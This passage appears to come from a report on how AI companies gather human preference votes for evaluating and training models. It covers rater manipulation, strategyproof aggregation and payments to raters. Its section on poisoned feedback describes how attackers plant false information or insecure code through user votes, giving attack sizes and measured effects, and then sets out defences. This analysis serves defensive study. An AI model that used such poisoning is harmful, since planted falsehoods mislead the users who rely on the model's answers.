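Checking the panel against human votes takes the most time. Awuni and colleagues had three people label 400 pairs each, then excluded one of them for unreliable work. The other two agreed on 266 pairs. The AI panel matched them on 57% of those, while always giving the most common label would have matched 42%. If each pair takes five minutes, two people need a combined 67 hours or so to label all 400. Scientific work takes much longer to judge. At half an hour per result, two scientists would need a combined 200 hours to both score the same 200 results, and the panel's measured rate of agreement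 with them could still be off by about seven percentage points.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to good practice with AI judges, also recommends deciding how often to repeat the evaluation. This matters because companies update their models, sometimes without changing the name. The organiser can reuse the human labels and rerun only the AI judges, which is cheap, but should keep the labels private so that no developer can train a judge on them.

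## Collecting preference comparisons for training from raters with a stake

AI companies also train models on pairwise votes, so a dishonest vote can change what a model says as well as where it ranks. The raters may be paid contractors or chatbot users, and some of them care about the result. A seller might want the chatbot to recommend its products, and a campaigner might want it to take one side in an argument. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that raters may be inattentive, and that a company's hiring process affects whose preferences it collects.

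### From votes to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes its three stages. The company first trains a language model on good answers written by people. It then collects comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that gives each answer a single number, its reward. Finally, the company adjusts the language model to write answers that earn high rewards.

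The second stage fits the natural exponential form of the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with rewards in place of ratings. If there are only two kinds of answer and one wins a share p of the votes, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose honest raters choose a cautious answer over a blunt one 60% of the time, but a minority always votes for the blunt one. In the third stage, companies normally penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal model's odds of being cautious are the original odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). The last column assumes the model starts out cautious 50% of the time and β is 0.1.

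| Raters who always vote for the blunt answer | Votes for the cautious answer | Reward gap | How often the trained model is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

The minority can reverse the reward once it makes up more than one in six raters. If honest raters had chosen the cautious answer 90% of the time, the minority would have needed to be 44% of the raters. A small group therefore has the most power over questions that divide honest people. With a heavier penalty, the trained model would follow the votes more closely and its answers would shift less.

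### Why an outvoted rater overstates

A rater can exaggerate a preference over a series of comparisons, though not in a single one. Someone who slightly prefers blunt answers might honestly choose them 60% of the time, but could feign a stronger preference by choosing them every time. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove that exaggerating always helps the rater when a company pools the votes and honest votes vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Exaggerating more always helps the rater more, as it does for a rater who can't bring an average score down as far as they want.

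Raters can compensate for other people's votes in the same way. Suppose a rater casts a tenth of the votes and thinks cautious answers should win 55% of the time, while everyone else chooses them 60% of the time. By the formula Ana used for the footbridge, the rater would need to choose the cautious answer only 10% of the time to bring the total to 55%, since 10 × 0.55 − 9 × 0.6 = 0.1. Honest voting would leave the total at 59.5%.

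Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the gain disappears if raters always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, because they then have nothing to exaggerate. But this result is for a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities the rewards imply. Raters have another way to cheat if a company trains its model to find the answer with the highest reward.

Suppose five raters compare every pair of three answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins eight comparisons, B seven and C none. The two raters who prefer B are outvoted on A against B, but they can lower A's total by falsely voting for C over A. A then has six wins, B still has seven and C has two. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their total wins if nothing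 restricts the rewards. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A.

### What real raters have done

No study appears to have observed real annotators casting compensatory votes in preference data. The nearest evidence is *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which found in five experiments that people change their behaviour to teach an AI. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. WashU Arts & Sciences adds that they kept doing so after learning that their choices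 no longer trained the AI.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments in which some participants would have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers. They tended to refuse, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation. Compensatory voting requires guessing other people's votes, so this is weak evidence that few people would do it spontaneously. But the experiments tested responses to unfair offers, not to votes that participants thought were wrong. Paid annotators may also behave differently from people playing for a few dollars.

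Carelessness may be a more common problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which annotators checked labels suggested by an AI. The annotators had a weak tendency to save work by leaving errors uncorrected, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

### What the fit can ignore when everyone is honest

Even when raters vote sincerely, the reward fitted to their votes can misrepresent their preferences. Ge and colleagues test likelihood fitting against two basic requirements. First, if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher reward. Second, if some possible reward function agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted reward should rank the answers in the same order. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both requirements.

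To illustrate their proof, suppose answers vary in detail and warmth. 60% of raters like both, especially warmth, while the other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Two answers are almost identical, but one is slightly warmer and slightly less detailed. Everyone prefers that one, the majority for its warmth and the minority for having less detail. But the other answers in the proof cause the fitted reward function to give detail a positive weight and warmth a weight close to zero. The answer everyone prefers then gets the lower reward because it has less detail.

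Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both requirements. It favours answers that beat the most others head to head, never overrules a unanimous preference, and considers only rankings that the reward function can produce. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing training methods. Meeting both requirements does not make a rule strategyproof.

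### What it costs to make lying pointless

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that raters care about how the final model behaves. Each rater has a weight for every feature of an answer and receives a fixed list of comparisons. An honest rater votes according to those weights, with the random variation that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, while a strategic rater votes as though the weights were different.

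In a version of their example, Ana cares only about accuracy, Ben cares only about friendliness, and the company wants the answer with the highest total value to both.

| | Accuracy | Friendliness | Total if both are honest | Total if Ana claims to hate friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second answer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ana's lie switches the choice to the second answer, which raises the value she gets from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves Ben with nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie also defeats a method designed to protect the worst-off rater.

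The damage is far greater in another of their examples, where one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody. The answer with this feature wins, though it is only very slightly better for the liar and worthless to everyone else. In this worst case, the liar has as much influence as all the other raters together, because the others report only mild preferences. A company could reduce the danger by limiting how strong a preference any one rater can express.

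Preventing manipulation completely can also lead to a much worse result for the raters as a group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k raters can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total value to raters. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem that if a rule has at least three possible outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, one person must decide the result. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. The shared choice is worth almost 10 in total, but a rule that follows one rater's preference achieves only about 1, even if that rater is chosen by lottery.

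Their own algorithm avoids this by assuming that the company can adjust each feature independently, which rules out the trade-off between accuracy and friendliness in the table. It estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. Moulin proved that raters can't gain by exaggerating their scores when the median is used, and here the same holds for each feature taken separately.

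The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because the company has to estimate the weights from a limited number of votes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rater can gain at most

κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. If everyone is honest, the loss in quality is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), with the second term also depending on coverage. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, the company needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in all.

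This guarantee of quality depends on the median preference being close to the mean. If two thirds of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −10, the median is 1 but the mean is −2.67, and recruiting more raters won't bring the two closer. The algorithm would then slightly please the majority while leaving everyone else much worse off.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much is lost with a different strategyproof method, which answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would. In theory it has the same weakness, and the loss can be unlimited. But the loss was modest in four sets of real preferences, covering kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, because none of them had a small group with very strong views opposed by a nearly indifferent majority. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would still have been worse off than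 if the model had chosen at random.

A company could instead limit how much anyone may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this protected the worst-off people but reduced the average benefit, mainly because of a few people with unusual preferences. A limit would also give raters a reason to exaggerate their losses, since the calculation gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise lose more than the limit allows.

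### Paying raters for comparisons

Peer prediction needs some adjustment for comparisons, because the payment rule with the subtraction treated grant applications as interchangeable, but a vote on A against B is related to a vote on B against C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment on that relationship in *Carrot and Stick*. They assume that preferences are transitive on average: if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C even more often.

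Suppose Ana compares answer A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Carla compares C with A. Each says whether the first answer in the pair is better. Ana earns $1 if her response matches Ben's and loses $1 if it matches Carla's. If she prefers A to B, she should expect C to be more likely to beat B than to beat A, say 60% versus 40%. An honest "yes" then earns her 20 cents on average, while a false "no" loses her 20 cents. If all three always say "yes", her gain and loss cancel out, so nobody profits from answering without reading.

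Chen and colleagues tried the rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. With their real preferences, more than 75% would have received a positive average payment, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. The researchers had chosen a group with fairly similar tastes. They also calculated the payments afterwards, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the money. The rule can reward lying when opinions are polarised. For example, someone who loves new gadgets might earn more by lying if the payment depends on two people who distrust new gadgets.

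Like the rule for grant applications, this one pays raters more if they all judge by length. If A is longer than B and C's length is random, C is longer than B two thirds of the time and longer than A one third of the time, so each rater would earn about 33 cents instead of 20. The rule also depends on raters wanting only the payment, so it wouldn't deter a seller who could gain thousands of dollars from a chatbot's recommendation.

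### Poisoned feedback

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, say that AI providers often train on feedback from ordinary users as well as from hired annotators. They showed that a user who can only send requests and vote on the answers may be able to plant false information in the answers other users get. They tested this on two open models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

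In the main experiments, an attacker supplied 10% of 2,000 training examples. Before the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on 5% of two-choice questions. Afterward, it did so on up to 65%. With false financial news, 100 bad examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Performance on a general test hardly changed, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

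The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them bad, the model went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the financial news. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after the standard attack, probably because the model already knew how to write it.

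*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models trained with 10% poisoned pairs preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to new answers. Attackers may find it easier to change a model's style. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which an annotator made a model's answers noticeably longer by reversing selected votes, with little harm to its other behaviour.

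Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. If so, honest users can't protect a model just by outnumbering attackers. But the greatest dilution they tested was 100 to one, and a large company might have millions of votes. They also couldn't evaluate the safeguards in commercial systems.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes a defence that estimates how far to trust each rater while it trains the reward model. It can count a rater's votes normally, ignore them or reverse them. Reversal recovers useful information from someone who always votes for the worse answer. The only extra data the method needs is a label that identifies each rater, but most raters must be reliable. Otherwise it could count the attackers' votes normally and reverse everyone else's, because the votes would be equally consistent with either group being the reliable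 one.

Like weighting raters by past agreement, this method can penalise honest dissent and rate a patient attacker as reliable if they vote dishonestly on only one topic. Reversing votes makes the penalty for dissent worse. If 30% of raters honestly prefer blunt answers, the method might count their votes in favour of caution.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using known differences between models to decide which users' votes to keep and how to weight them. A user who often prefers the answers of a clearly weaker model is probably not reading carefully. This should work well against random clicking, but less well against a user who lies about only one topic.

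### Decisions for whoever collects the votes

The choice of raters determines much of the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that pooling votes weights each group by its share of the votes, even if nobody chose those weights. If 30% of a chatbot's users want blunt answers but only 10% of its annotators do, the company would have to count each of those annotators' votes about four times as much as anyone else's to correct the imbalance. Some annotators might then pretend to belong to that group, so the company should record group membership before it announces the weights.

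The rater pool should exclude people with a direct financial interest, but not people who dislike AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate because they trusted its suggestions less.

Companies also have to decide what to tell raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand how a company combines their votes. Experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest that merely knowing their choices will train an AI can lead people to choose differently. Hiding the training from raters would be unfair, and determined attackers would guess it anyway. A reasonable compromise is to tell raters that their votes train a model, but not to show them how others have voted or which comparisons count most.

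A company could test for compensatory voting as a forum can, by showing the current vote to only a random half of its annotators. It would need at least about 1,560 votes in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of votes for the losing side.

As on Arena, a limit on each account's votes works only if it is hard for one person to create many accounts. If an attack takes 100 bad votes and each account can cast 20, the attacker needs only five accounts. A limit of two votes per account on any one topic would raise that to 50, while still letting people vote on many topics. It would also discard most votes from a doctor who rates only medical answers, so the company could verify such experts and give them a higher limit.

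Low limits on votes per rater are a problem for methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately. The √(d/n) term in Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee is 0.87 with 15 features and 20 votes per rater, but 0.1 with 1,500 votes. The median method therefore suits a paid panel better than a crowd of occasional users.

Whichever raters it uses, the company should keep every vote, with a code in place of the rater's name. If it keeps only the winner, a pair that raters split six to four looks the same as one they decided ten to nothing. With the full record, the company can retrain without the votes from a suspicious group of accounts and see what changes. It can also see where people disagree, and let users choose between cautious and blunt answers.

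Finally, the company can mix in comparisons whose correct answer it already knows. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) recommends using a few such items to estimate raters' errors before choosing how to collect the rest. With 20 checks and a pass mark of 15, a rater who is right 90% of the time passes 99% of the time, and one who clicks at random passes 2% of the time. A strategic rater will also pass if every check is about arithmetic, because they have no stake in those answers. Some checks should therefore be factual questions on topics where raters do have a stake, such as whether a product has a particular safety fault. After training, the company should ask the model open-ended questions on the same topics, because a general test can miss a planted falsehood.
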